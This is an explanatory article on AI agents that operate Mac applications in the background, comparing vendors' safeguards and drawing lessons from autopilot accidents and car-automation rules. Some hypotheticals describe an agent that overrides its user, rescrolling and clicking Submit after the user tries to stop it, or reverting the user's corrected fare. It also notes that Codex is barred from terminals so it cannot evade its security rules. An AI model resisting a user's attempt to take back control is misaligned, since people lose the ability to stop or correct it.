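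Competitors soon followed. Within a week, the company Cua released Cua Driver, free software that lets any agent work on a Mac in this way. Anthropic announced background operation for Claude on 2 September, in a post quoted in KOCPC's *Claude can now operate your computer in the background*. Google added the feature to the Gemini app on 19 November for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026).

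### How an agent clicks without moving the pointer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published detailed explanations of how their versions work, but Cua has. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) starts with the simplest way for a program to click on a Mac, which is to put the click into the same stream of events as the physical mouse, as SendInput does on Windows. macOS then moves the pointer to where the click happens.

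A program can instead send the click directly to a single process (one running application). The click then bypasses the shared stream, and the pointer stays where the user left it. The program can send keystrokes the same way, and they reach only that application.

Many applications ignore a click unless their window is active. When someone switches to an application, macOS normally makes it active, so that it accepts input, and raises its window above the others, sometimes switching to another Space (one of the Mac's virtual desktops) to do so. Cua Driver activates the application without raising its window. Bonacci found this method in yabai, a window-arranging program that had used it for years.

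Bridge's developer got the same result in a different way. Bridge's agent intercepts the message that would notify the user's application that it had lost focus, then clicks once in the centre of the target window, which usually activates the window and does nothing else. Both applications then behave as the active one, although Macs are designed around a single input focus. In a screenshot of Apple Music and Chrome, the three coloured buttons in the corner are lit in both windows, whereas macOS normally dims them in a background window.

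Browsers are a further obstacle because they check whether a click comes from a real person and ignore many that come from a program. Cua and Bridge both report that their clicks work in Chrome, but they give different explanations. Both rely on parts of macOS that Apple does not document, and Bridge warns that its method may depend on bugs, so a macOS update could break either of them.

The agent needs none of this if the application has a good accessibility tree. The harness sends the application a request to press the button listed as "Submit", and the application presses it, even if another window covers it. Scrolling doesn't matter either, because the harness identifies the button by name rather than by its position on the screen. According to MacStories, Codex mainly works this way and uses screenshots and simulated clicks as a fallback.

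Accessibility trees can be very long, and a single button may sit 20 levels deep. Bonacci also found that in Slack, Notion and many other applications, the tree stops updating when another window covers the application, unless the agent's software registers as a listener in a particular way.

According to Cua, Cua Driver also works in the background on Windows by sending messages to one window. So although Codex needs the active desktop there, the limit is probably in OpenAI's software rather than in Windows.

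### What each company promises

Most of OpenAI's rules for Codex concern which applications it may use. Codex asks before it uses an application unless the user has chosen to always allow that application. It cannot operate terminals or its own app, because it could use them to get around its security rules, and it cannot approve macOS permission requests. OpenAI advises users who want to keep using their browser while Codex works to have Codex use a different one.

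Anthropic says Claude does not take over the pointer or keyboard and "generally waits" if the user is typing. Some tasks still need the full screen, and Anthropic says Claude asks permission the first time this happens in each session.

Gemini puts more emphasis on supervision. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an "isolated background window" with a live preview in the chat, so the user can watch the agent without bringing its window forward. The user chooses which applications Gemini can access, can pause it at any time and approves key actions in advance. Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps* adds that Gemini pauses for logins and payments. Google does not explain what isolates the window, but the isolation evidently does not extend to the user's files or accounts, since the suggested tasks include editing photos in the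 user's own design software and using a local folder to list clothes for sale.

Google's preview matters because a background agent is easy to forget. Codex's floating pointer also helps. Bridge's developer calls the pointer "visual theater", since the clicks would work without it, but it does show the user which window the agent is working in. It wiggles while the model is thinking, according to MacStories.

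Apple is testing its own indicator in macOS 27.3. It appears in the menu bar whenever one application controls another through a new permission called System & App Protection Override, and early testers found no way to dismiss it. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) quotes one who found it "super annoying" for window managers they had already approved. Users will also be able to limit which applications an agent can reach, for example Mail but not Messages, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, which gives December 2026 as the expected public release date. Agents that already have broad access will keep it until the user changes it.

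If a harmless window manager keeps the indicator lit all the time, it gives the user little information when an agent starts work. The preview is more informative, but only if the user looks at it.

### Waiting for the user to stop typing

Claude's waiting is an example of deferring. Claude generally leaves the keyboard alone, but according to Gangwar, when it does need the keyboard, it waits before taking over. Waiting would also help when the user and the agent are in the same application.

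Anthropic does not say how long the user must be idle before Claude acts. At 40 words a minute, keystrokes come about 0.3 seconds apart, so a one-second wait would be enough to keep Claude from interrupting a word. But writers often stop for several seconds to think of the next sentence, and Claude would then interrupt their thinking. A ten-second wait would make this less common, but Claude might rarely get to act if the user writes all afternoon.

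In the expense-form example, Codex and Gemini would presumably click Submit at second 6 in their own windows. Claude would presumably do the same if the user were only moving the mouse, but would generally wait if the user were typing.

If the user types for 20 seconds after Claude takes a screenshot, Claude's deferred click is based on a screenshot that is 20 seconds old, unless the harness takes a new one first. Anthropic does not say whether it does. Deferring reduces the chance of a collision but makes it more likely that the agent acts on an outdated screenshot, so a harness that waits should also take a new screenshot before it acts. Cua Driver enforces part of this. When its software has picked out a target from a screenshot, the driver refuses the click if the screenshot is more than 60 seconds old or if the agent has already used it for another action.

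Deferring also gives the user time to object. Someone who sees a mistake and starts typing "wait, the taxi amount is wrong" into the chat could finish the sentence before the agent clicks, provided the agent also defers to typing in the chat.

### When the agent has to come to the front

Background operation fails mainly in programs such as the 3D modelling tool Blender, the game engine Unity and most games. They draw their interface on a canvas, as one large picture, so the accessibility tree often contains no buttons, and they ignore clicks sent to a single process. Cua Driver can raise the window, deliver the click and then restore the application the user was in. Cua's *Troubleshoot* advises doing this "while nobody is using the machine", so the workaround is poorly suited to a user who wants to keep working alongside the agent.

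Google suggests using Gemini to set up 3D scenes, so it had to deal with this problem. Appleosophy reports that Google has added connectors for Blender and the design program Autodesk Fusion. Connectors link Gemini directly to an application without going through the screen, which may be how it avoids taking the foreground.

Cua documents several smaller failures on the Mac:

- In a minimized window, pressing Return, Space or Tab in a field has no effect.
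- A simulated right-click on a web page in Chrome arrives as a left-click, which could follow a link instead of opening a menu.
- Windows built with SwiftUI, one of Apple's programming toolkits, lose most of their accessibility tree if they are on another Space.
- Starting an application can bring its window to the front, as Cua warns in its setup guide.

Even a short interruption can do harm. If the agent's window comes to the front for one second, a user typing at 40 words a minute sends it about three keystrokes, and one of them could be Enter. In *I had a focus guard. macOS Tahoe walked through it three times*, the developer כהן describes a user typing a message in Slack when an agent's work brings Safari to the front, and three keystrokes land in Safari's address bar. כהן had already written a guard against this, but it failed three times on macOS Tahoe, the version Apple released in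 2025.

An agent can ask before it takes over the screen, but when it asks matters. Claude asks once per session, so a user who agreed at 9:00 may be presenting their screen to colleagues when Claude next needs it at 11:30. Waiting for a pause in typing would not help, because a presenter may not touch the keyboard for minutes. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, needs separate approval before it brings a window forward. Asking each time also interrupts the user, but much less than losing the window does.

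### OpenGCUA's order of preference

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, turn these compromises into an explicit procedure. OpenGCUA is a set of open tools for computer-use agents from researchers at Alibaba, and on the Mac it operates applications through Cua Driver. Its harness prefers three methods in this order:

1. It uses an accessibility action on a particular button or field.
2. If that is unavailable or does not work, it sends input to a position in one window.
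3. If that fails too, it uses the foreground, after coordinating with the user.

The user may still notice when an agent sends input to a single window, because some applications accept such input only when they are in front. The harness therefore has to know what each application supports.

Before moving down the list, the agent also has to determine that the last attempt failed. This can be difficult because some applications report a new value in a field without having stored it. Cua Driver therefore reports a change as confirmed only when it can read the result back through the accessibility tree, and marks many other changes as unverifiable. The agent is supposed to look again before it tries anything else. If it treated an unverifiable click on Submit as a failure and moved on to the next method, it could submit the expense claim twice.

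Zhou and colleagues also explain why success on benchmarks does not carry over to a computer that somebody is using. A benchmark gives the agent a prepared machine that nobody else is using and a single instruction. On a real computer, unrelated applications open and move windows while the model is computing its next action. The user changes the request halfway through. The files the agent needs are mixed in with similarly named ones, and a login may have expired. Most importantly for sharing a screen, the agent cannot assume that it caused every change it sees, or that it alone controls the pointer, keyboard or focused window.

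The model also has to choose which window to look at. In one trial, Qwen3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, was working on an Amazon page in the background. It requested a screenshot of the whole desktop and got the login page of another shop, Taobao, which was in front. It then brought the Amazon page forward and took another screenshot. GPT-6 Astra, with the same harness, captured the Amazon page directly. If someone had been using the Mac, Qwen's approach would have taken the foreground from them just to read a web page. So even when the software supports background operation, whether the user is interrupted depends partly on the model.

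The main trials were four tasks on a real Mac: solving puzzles in a spreadsheet, filling in a visa application, checking snacks against a list of dietary restrictions, and comparing hotel prices in Paris. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max completed three each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed two. Astra averaged 34.5 steps per task, and Qwen averaged 50.8.

Zhou and colleagues do not mention anyone using the Mac during these runs, and they list benchmarks with user interaction as future work. The results show that agents can do useful work on an ordinary Mac with this harness, but they do not measure how often the agent and the user disturb each other.

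Cua's tests come closer to answering that question. A background action passes only if the application's state changed while the focus, window order, real pointer and frontmost application stayed the same. But Cua runs these tests on small programs written for the purpose, with no one working alongside the agent. MacStories' reviewer did work alongside the agent, but only for one day and on unrelated tasks.

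### What two windows still share

If the user and the agent have separate windows, they no longer compete for the pointer, and their keystrokes rarely go to the wrong window. But they can ignore each other only if they are also working on different things. Applications pass things to one another. In Anthropic's example, a link that Claude clicks in the user's email program may open in Chrome, even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

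More serious conflicts arise when the user and the agent use the same clipboard, document or account. For example, a user might be writing to a colleague about a business trip while the agent completes the expense claim for it.

**The clipboard.** A Mac normally has one clipboard for all applications, so the user and the agent can overwrite what the other has copied. For example, the user copies the hotel's address from a booking email, and three seconds later the agent copies "184.50" from a receipt to paste into the form. When the user pastes into the message to the colleague, they get 184.50 instead of the address. Similarly, if the user copies a paragraph after the agent copies the amount, the agent pastes the paragraph into the Amount field.

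If sharing the clipboard causes the wrong value to be pasted, the user may notice a number where an address should be, but the agent finds out only if it checks the field again. OpenAI says Codex can interact with the clipboard in the application it operates, but gives no rule for sharing it. An agent can usually avoid the problem by writing the value directly into the field through the accessibility tree, as Cua Driver allows, instead of using the clipboard.

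**The document.** Next, suppose the receipts are listed in a spreadsheet that the user and the agent both have open in the same application. The agent's input now goes to the same process as the user's, and in many applications that process has only one active window and one selected cell. If the agent selects cell D7 while the user is typing in B3, the rest of the user's text may end up in D7. This is probably why OpenAI recommends a separate browser, not just a separate window.

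Even if the user and the agent take turns, they usually share one undo history. If the user types a wrong date and the agent then fills in a row, pressing Command+Z will undo the agent's last entry and leave the wrong date in place.

**The account.** Using a different browser solves the problem of the shared process, but both browsers may be signed in to the same expense website. Suppose the agent has opened a draft claim in Chrome with a taxi fare of 48, which should be 84. The user notices the error in Safari and corrects it. If the website saves the whole form each time, this can happen:

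| Time | User, in Safari | Agent, in Chrome | Claim on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | | Opens the draft | Taxi 48, hotel empty |
| 10:01 | Changes the taxi fare to 84 and saves | | Taxi 84, hotel empty |
| 10:02 | | Enters 310 for the hotel and saves | Taxi 48, hotel 310 |

The claim now comes to 358 instead of 394, and the user has no reason to check it again after correcting the fare and seeing the correction saved. The agent's page showed 48 the whole time, because an open web page often does not update when someone changes the record elsewhere. A new screenshot just before saving would also have shown 48, so the agent was not careless.

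Separate windows made this conflict harder to notice. In one shared window, the agent's next screenshot would have shown 84, though the agent might have misjudged who typed it.

OpenAI warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account, so a site's history may not show whether the user or the agent made a change.

Some websites prevent this by numbering each version of a record and refusing to overwrite a newer one. On other sites, the agent can reload the form before saving, compare it with the version it started from and ask the user about any differences. This takes one more page load and perhaps one more model call, which is minor compared with an underpaid claim. A change made in the few seconds between the reload and the save could still be overwritten.

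### When to separate and when to share a window

An agent works best in the background when it is producing something new. In the hotel comparison, the agent reads public websites and writes a spreadsheet that nobody else has open. The user can do other things meanwhile, and a mistake does no harm until someone relies on the file. Keeping the agent's work separate can also limit its access. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes a built-in browser with its own logins and tabs, so by default Claude can use only the accounts that the user has signed in to there.

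Users can undo much of this separation by importing cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. They don't have to log in again, but Claude then has access to the same accounts in a window the user may not be watching, which is how the taxi fare went wrong.

Working in one window is better when the user and the agent need to look at the same thing. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a ChatGPT panel that opens next to the page the user is viewing in Chrome. The user can ask about a chart on that page, or have ChatGPT change a filter or fill in a form. The user is already signed in and has the right report open, so ChatGPT can start from there. A user who sees a wrong amount appear can object at once, and the agent can see the user's corrections without needing a description.

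The drawback is that the user and the agent have to take turns again. If the user scrolls to read something, the agent's next click may miss, and OpenAI does not say what ChatGPT does when the user clicks on the page it is working on. A rule like Claude's, which has the agent wait for the user to finish and then look at the page again, would be more useful here than in a separate window, where the two are less likely to interfere with each other.

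Whether the user and the agent can both change the same record matters more than the number of windows. For the expense claim, the agent could collect the receipts and fill in the draft in the background while the user leaves the claim alone. The agent would then pause while the user checks the draft in the agent's window, so that any correction is on the page when the agent resumes.

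## When pilots push against the autopilot

Separate windows don't keep a user and an agent apart when both are editing the same expense claim. If the user grabs the mouse, the harness has to decide whether the user wants to take over. Aircraft designers face a similar decision, because a pilot can push on the control column while the autopilot is flying. An aircraft crashed in 1972 after a light push apparently made the autopilot stop holding altitude without the crew noticing. Another crashed in 1994 after the autopilot kept working against a pilot's push until he could no longer lower the nose.

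### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they investigated. The captain told the first officer (the copilot) to engage the autopilot, and six minutes later the aircraft hit the ground. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructs those minutes from the flight and voice recorders.

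The Lockheed L-1011's autopilot could hold the aircraft at a fixed altitude. If a pilot pressed on the column with about 15 pounds of force (7 kg), altitude hold switched off and the autopilot only kept the nose at its current angle. The pilot could then change that angle with light pressure. This basic mode, called control wheel steering, was convenient for a pilot who meant to climb or descend.

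About 80 seconds after the captain's order, the recorder registered a slight downward jolt and the aircraft lost 100 feet. From then on, the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. At about that time, the captain was sending the second officer (the flight engineer) to look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought the captain might have pressed on the column as he turned to speak, but could not confirm this. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, presents the accidental release of the altitude hold as fact.

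One of the pilots raised the nose and stopped the loss. Two minutes later, the pilots reduced engine power, probably on purpose, because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. The autopilot would have raised the nose to stay at 2,000 feet if altitude hold had been on, but it was off, so the aircraft began to descend.

The cockpit gave few signs of the change. A small light went out above the instrument panel, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from each pilot's display. The lever that engaged the autopilot stayed where it was, and the autopilot kept steering left and right. About half a minute after the jolt, the first officer set a new heading and the aircraft turned to it, which probably reassured the crew that the autopilot was working.

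There were two more chances to notice. At 1,750 feet a chord sounded for half a second, and nobody commented on it. An amber light would also have flashed, but Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. Later an air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar display. The equipment sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few seconds, so the controller only asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew asked to turn back. Seven seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

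The accident killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died later of their injuries. The nose wheel had been down all along, and both bulbs in the green light had burned out.

The NTSB named the crew's failure to watch the instruments as the probable cause, which is fair, since the altimeters showed the descent the whole time. But it also found that the crew did not know how little force could change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Eastern's rules required pilots to use the more automatic modes, so the crew had almost no practice with control wheel steering. The captain had flown 29,700 hours, 280 of them on this type of aircraft.

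The NTSB asked for the flashing light to work at every altitude, and Eastern apparently had to modify its aircraft. The NTSB did not ask Lockheed to change the force that released altitude hold. The larger change was that airlines began to teach crews to divide the work so that one pilot always flies while others deal with a fault. United adopted this training in 1981, and the FAA later made it compulsory. The FAA also concludes that an unintended change of autopilot mode must be "obvious and attention-getting".

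### China Airlines Flight 140

An airliner has two sets of surfaces at the tail for raising and lowering its nose. The pilot's column moves the elevators, hinged flaps at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser itself also tilts, and pilots or the autopilot use it for lasting adjustments, called trim, so that nobody has to keep pushing on the column. On the Airbus A300-600R, the stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, and when it tilts far enough, the elevators cannot counteract it.

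On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya in Japan at night, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb away. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots move both in the same direction when they reduce power. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese investigation, gives this sequence:

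| Seconds after the mistake | Pilots | Aircraft and automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the lever | Thrust rises and go-around mode comes on |
| 5 | The captain points out the mistake | The aircraft levels off, too high for the landing |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | The autopilots start in go-around mode and begin tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose |
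| 32 | The first officer is pushing the column forward | The stabiliser reaches almost its full nose-up position |
| 44 | The first officer turns the autopilots off | The stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | The first officer is still pushing | A protection against stalling adds thrust, which raises the nose further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | The aircraft starts to climb |
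| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies full power | The nose rises to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalls |
| 100 | | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The first officer's push moved the elevators, so at first the aircraft descended roughly as he wanted. But the push did not cancel the automatic trim. The autopilot was in go-around mode, so it tilted the stabiliser to bring the aircraft back to its climb path. The harder he pushed, the more the two surfaces opposed each other, and as long as they nearly balanced, the problem did not show in the aircraft's movement. Turning the autopilots off did not help because the stabiliser stayed in its last position. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

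In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg (33 pounds) would have disconnected the autopilot, but not in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic landing. Airbus may have made these exceptions so that an accidental bump couldn't disconnect the autopilot close to the ground. A similar bump probably released Flight 401's altitude hold.

**What the crew believed.** The Commission could not establish who engaged the autopilots or why, since neither pilot mentioned it at the time. The crew probably hoped the autopilots would bring the aircraft back to its landing path. The captain may not have realised they were on, or may have thought the first officer had already switched out of go-around mode. He had also flown the Boeing 747, where a pilot could overpower the autopilot, and may have believed he could do the same in this aircraft.

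Pressing the button for landing mode did not take the plane out of go-around mode, because the pilots first had to choose one new mode for vertical control and another for steering. The first officer also seems to have pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times to relieve the force on the column, but the switch did not work while an autopilot was on.

No sound warned the pilots that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus had originally fitted one, but British regulators found that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for a reduction. Airbus then silenced it completely whenever the autopilot was fully in control. The remaining signs were an indicator and a turning wheel between the seats, out of the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

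The operating manual warned that overriding the autopilot in these modes could be dangerous. The Commission found the manual confusing because it also described the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot. A pilot who suspected a fault could therefore read the manual as both allowing and forbidding the override.

Crews had recovered Airbus aircraft from similar trouble in 1985, 1989 and 1991. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes the 1985 case, in which the crew pushed against an autopilot that was holding 4,200 feet and ended up with the nose 24 degrees high. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed with more than 15 kg in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines decided to install it when the computers next needed repair. The Commission concluded that the modification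 would have prevented the dangerous trim.

After the crash, the French authorities made the modification mandatory, and China Airlines had completed it by September 1994. The modification did not remove the problem below 400 feet. The NTSB (1994) asked the FAA to require an autopilot that disconnects at any altitude and in any mode when a pilot pushes hard enough. It also asked for an alert whenever the stabiliser moves, whether a pilot or the autopilot moves it.

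### Mode awareness and automation surprise

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with cockpit automation in the 1990s and described the pilots' side of this problem. **Mode awareness** means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. An **automation surprise** happens when the automation does something its operator did not expect, for example because it changed modes without the operator noticing.

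In a simulator experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods tested airline pilots' understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. The simulated flight included events that had confused pilots, according to earlier surveys and incident reports. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but their misunderstandings showed up in unusual ones, particularly when they had little time.

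Flight 401's crew lacked basic mode awareness, since they thought altitude hold was on. The Nagoya captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer so twice, after pointing out the lever. But he apparently did not know how the mode would respond to a push on the column, or how to leave it. A clearer label might have helped Flight 401's crew, but it would not have given the Nagoya captain any new information.

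A "Paused" label on a computer-use agent can have the same weakness. Suppose an agent stops clicking when the user moves the mouse, but a script it started earlier keeps uploading receipts to an expense claim. The label is misleading because only the clicking has stopped. If it read "Paused, still uploading 4 receipts", the user would know what to expect.

The FAA began its own study of cockpit automation after the Nagoya crash. In its 1996 report, the study team listed several problems, including autopilots that could attempt manoeuvres a pilot would not expect and manuals with too little information about what an autopilot could and could not do.

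### What the US rule now requires

The FAA rewrote its standard for autopilots in 2006. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), the changes covered override, speed protection and cockpit displays for newly certified airliners and larger business jets. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system* is the current text, in section 25.1329 of the federal aviation rules. Its main requirements for passing control between pilot and autopilot are these:

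- Each pilot must have a button on the control wheel that quickly disengages the autopilot.
- The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew overrides it by force.
- In normal conditions, disengaging it must not cause more than a minor disturbance to the flight path, one that the crew can easily handle.
- When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning they can see and hear, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.
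- The display must show the current mode, any mode waiting to take effect, and any change from one mode to another. The position of a switch does not count as a display.

The last requirement would rule out relying on a lever like Flight 401's, which stayed in place after altitude hold switched off. The requirement for a sound applies when the autopilot disengages, but Flight 401's autopilot stayed engaged and changed mode, so the rule on displays would apply instead.

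The rule doesn't specify how many pounds of force should override the autopilot. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, says the autopilot should disengage when the crew applies a significant force, meaning one that shows they intend to overpower it. A gentle bump on the column as a pilot gets into or out of the seat should not disengage it. This is a compromise between the problems in the two accidents, since the autopilot has to let go, but not at the slightest touch.

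*SE032*, a set of design goals for autopilots, likewise says they should yield to significant force on the controls. It also says the autopilot should tell the crew if the aircraft responds very differently from what the autopilot has been commanded to do. Such a warning could have helped at Nagoya, where the aircraft was descending with its automation set to climb. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* advises pilots to be ready to fly by hand in every phase of flight, because an autopilot can disconnect without their command.

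### From the control column to the mouse

In the expense-form example, an agent that followed the current autopilot rule would cancel the click on Submit if the user moved the mouse firmly at second 4. It would also give a visible and audible alert that it had stopped.

An agent with Flight 401's fault would also cancel the click, but without telling the user. A user who only wanted to look at the calendar might close the laptop believing the claim had been submitted, and find out it hadn't when the money did not arrive. An agent with the Nagoya fault would keep trying to submit. If the user scrolled the Submit button out of view to stop it, the agent would scroll back and click.

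At Nagoya, the autopilot was still set to climb, so its trim compensated for the first officer's push as if it were a disturbance. An agent makes the same mistake when it changes the user's corrected taxi fare back to its own figure, even if the two never struggle over the pointer.

**A harness should yield completely.** Both autopilots gave up only part of their control. Flight 401's kept steering after it stopped holding altitude, and Nagoya's kept control of the stabiliser after it gave up the elevators. When a harness yields, it should discard any clicks left in the current batch and any model reply that has not yet arrived, and stop any scripts the agent has started. If it cannot stop something, such as an upload, it should tell the user.

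An autopilot must not jolt the aircraft when it disengages, and the harness should likewise leave the desktop in order when the user takes over. If the harness is holding down Shift at that moment, the user's next clicks may select text instead of placing the cursor, so the harness should release every key first. Releasing the mouse button halfway through a drag is riskier, because the file may drop into whatever folder is under the pointer. In many applications, the harness can cancel the drag by pressing Esc before it releases the button.

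The agent may also leave behind a change that the user cannot easily see, as the Nagoya autopilots did with the stabiliser. Suppose it has filtered a list of receipts to show only taxis. A user who takes over sees two receipts out of seven and may conclude that the hotel bill is missing. A short message, such as "Stopped before submitting. The list is filtered to taxis," would prevent this.

**Alerts should stay until the user dismisses them.** The FAA suggests that the amber light on Eastern's L-1011s may have been suppressed at low altitude to avoid needless alerts, and Airbus removed the trim sound because it played too often. Either alert might have helped the pilots. Users will also want to silence an agent whose alerts are needless or too frequent, as the early complaints about Apple's new menu-bar indicator show. A harness could drop the sound while the user is sharing their screen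 but leave a written message in place until the user dismisses it, since a brief sound like Flight 401's half-second chord is easy to miss.

**The same action should have the same effect in every mode.** Most pilots probably learn from experience what a push on the column does, but at Nagoya that experience did not apply in go-around mode. Codex also behaves differently by mode, since touching the mouse relocks the Mac only during locked use. A user accustomed to that may expect the same touch to stop Codex on an unlocked Mac. A stop button that works in every mode would be a useful backup, like the button on the pilot's control wheel.

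Some of the cockpit's solutions do not fit a desktop. Without a way to measure force, a harness would have to judge intention from the distance, speed or duration of a mouse movement, much as cars combine force with duration. The first officer at Nagoya could feel something pushing back, though he did not report it to the captain. A desktop user would feel no resistance and would have to notice the conflict on the screen.

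Training is the biggest difference between a pilot and a computer user, but the accidents do not show that training makes up for a confusing design. Both crews held valid qualifications, and both misunderstood the automation at the critical moment. An office worker who installed an agent last week has no simulator sessions or second pilot, and probably has not read the manual. Any rule that depends on a caution in the documentation will fail for most users.

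An aircraft also cannot stop while the crew works out who is in control. If an autopilot disengages by mistake and nobody notices, the aircraft may descend into the ground, so designers have good reason to make autopilots ignore small bumps to the controls. An expense form can normally stay open for an hour without harm. Because a needless stop does little harm there, the calculation for stop keys implies that an agent should yield on much weaker evidence than an autopilot does, provided it tells the user that it has yielded.

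Some desktop tasks have deadlines. A login code may expire in 30 seconds, or the expense system may close for the month at midnight. If the user knocks the mouse at 23:55 and leaves the room, an agent that stops quietly fails in the same way as Flight 401's autopilot. It should yield, but it should also message the user's phone to say that the claim has not been submitted.

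## When drivers turn the wheel against the automation

Car makers face the same problem as aircraft autopilot designers, but drivers have less training than pilots and sit with a hand or knee close to the wheel. Designers have to decide how hard the driver must turn the wheel before the automation disengages. A United Nations regulation specifies how they must make this decision for one kind of car automation.

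### How firmly the driver has to turn

UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car without the driver's help. The system may switch on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic, and it may not exceed 130 km/h. While it is on, the driver may use the car's screen for things other than driving. A driver who touches the wheel may therefore be reacting to a hazard, or may have touched it by accident while reaching for a coffee.

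The driver's steering overrides the automation when it "exceeds a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". UNECE requires that threshold to include "a specified force and duration". Both are needed, since a knee can knock the wheel hard for a tenth of a second and a resting hand can weigh on it lightly for minutes. A driver who wants to steer usually pushes firmly and keeps pushing.

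The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. The system may treat drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements show that they are attending to the driving. UNECE doesn't specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold, but presumably it should lower it, since a driver who is watching the traffic probably has a reason to turn.

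UNECE gives no numbers either. Each manufacturer picks its own and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval. Two approved cars may therefore respond differently to the same push on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements to the current version, on topics such as data records and lane changes by heavy vehicles. None concerns steering override.

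The driver's input does not always override the automation. If the system detects that the driver is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input.

If the driver overrides the automation by steering while holding the wheel, the whole system switches off. The car must not then change to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holding its speed. Emergency braking and stability control stay on, and a corrective steering function may fade out gradually while the driver gets used to steering again. The system also has an off switch, which must stay visible and be protected against accidental presses, for instance by requiring a double press.

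### How the car hands control back

Sometimes the car has to initiate the handover, because the motorway is ending or a sensor has failed. It then issues what UNECE calls a transition demand, which combines a visual warning with a sound or a vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel.

If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts to stop itself. Unless something has failed badly, it waits at least ten seconds after the demand began, using that time to rouse the driver, because stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds, then another 160 metres or so if it brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for. After such a stop, the driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

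During a transition demand, the system asks the driver to take over. The driver can then do so by taking hold of the wheel, without pushing against it, as long as the system confirms that the driver is attentive. Before the demand, holding the wheel would not have been enough. A computer-use agent could follow the same principle. If it has just asked the user to take over at a login page, it should treat the first small movement of the mouse as the user taking over.

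UNECE is also specific about the driver's absence, while OpenAI left the user's absence vague in Operator's watch mode. The system issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

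### Feeling the automation through the wheel

Under the UN regulation, control passes from the system to the driver. In haptic shared control, both steer at once and each can sense what the other is doing through the wheel ("haptic" refers to touch). *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines it as a method in which human and automation both exert forces on a control, such as a steering wheel, whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle. A motor turns the wheel towards the angle the automation recommends, and the driver can go along with it or resist.

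The usual design behaves like a spring between the wheel and the recommended angle:

*F* = *K*(*x*ₒₚₜ − *x*)

Here *x* is the wheel's actual angle, *x*ₒₚₜ is the recommended angle, and *K* is the stiffness of the spring, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. The driver steers alone when *K* is zero, and the automation in effect steers alone when *K* is so high that nobody can overpower the motor.

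Suppose the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the recommended angle. A soft spring of 0.2 newton metres per degree would resist with 2 newton metres, which at the rim of an ordinary wheel feels like holding up a one-kilogram bag. A spring of 1 newton metre per degree would feel like holding up more than five kilograms, and few drivers would keep that up for long.

A driver can feel the wheel pull more quickly than read a display, and feeling it gives the driver some of the mode awareness that Flight 401's crew lacked. IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016), a set of tutorial slides, puts the delay of visual feedback at more than 200 milliseconds.

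Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) tested such a wheel with eleven people in a driving simulator. Abbink and colleagues report that the wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand (roughly, how much the drivers needed to look at the road) by about 29%.

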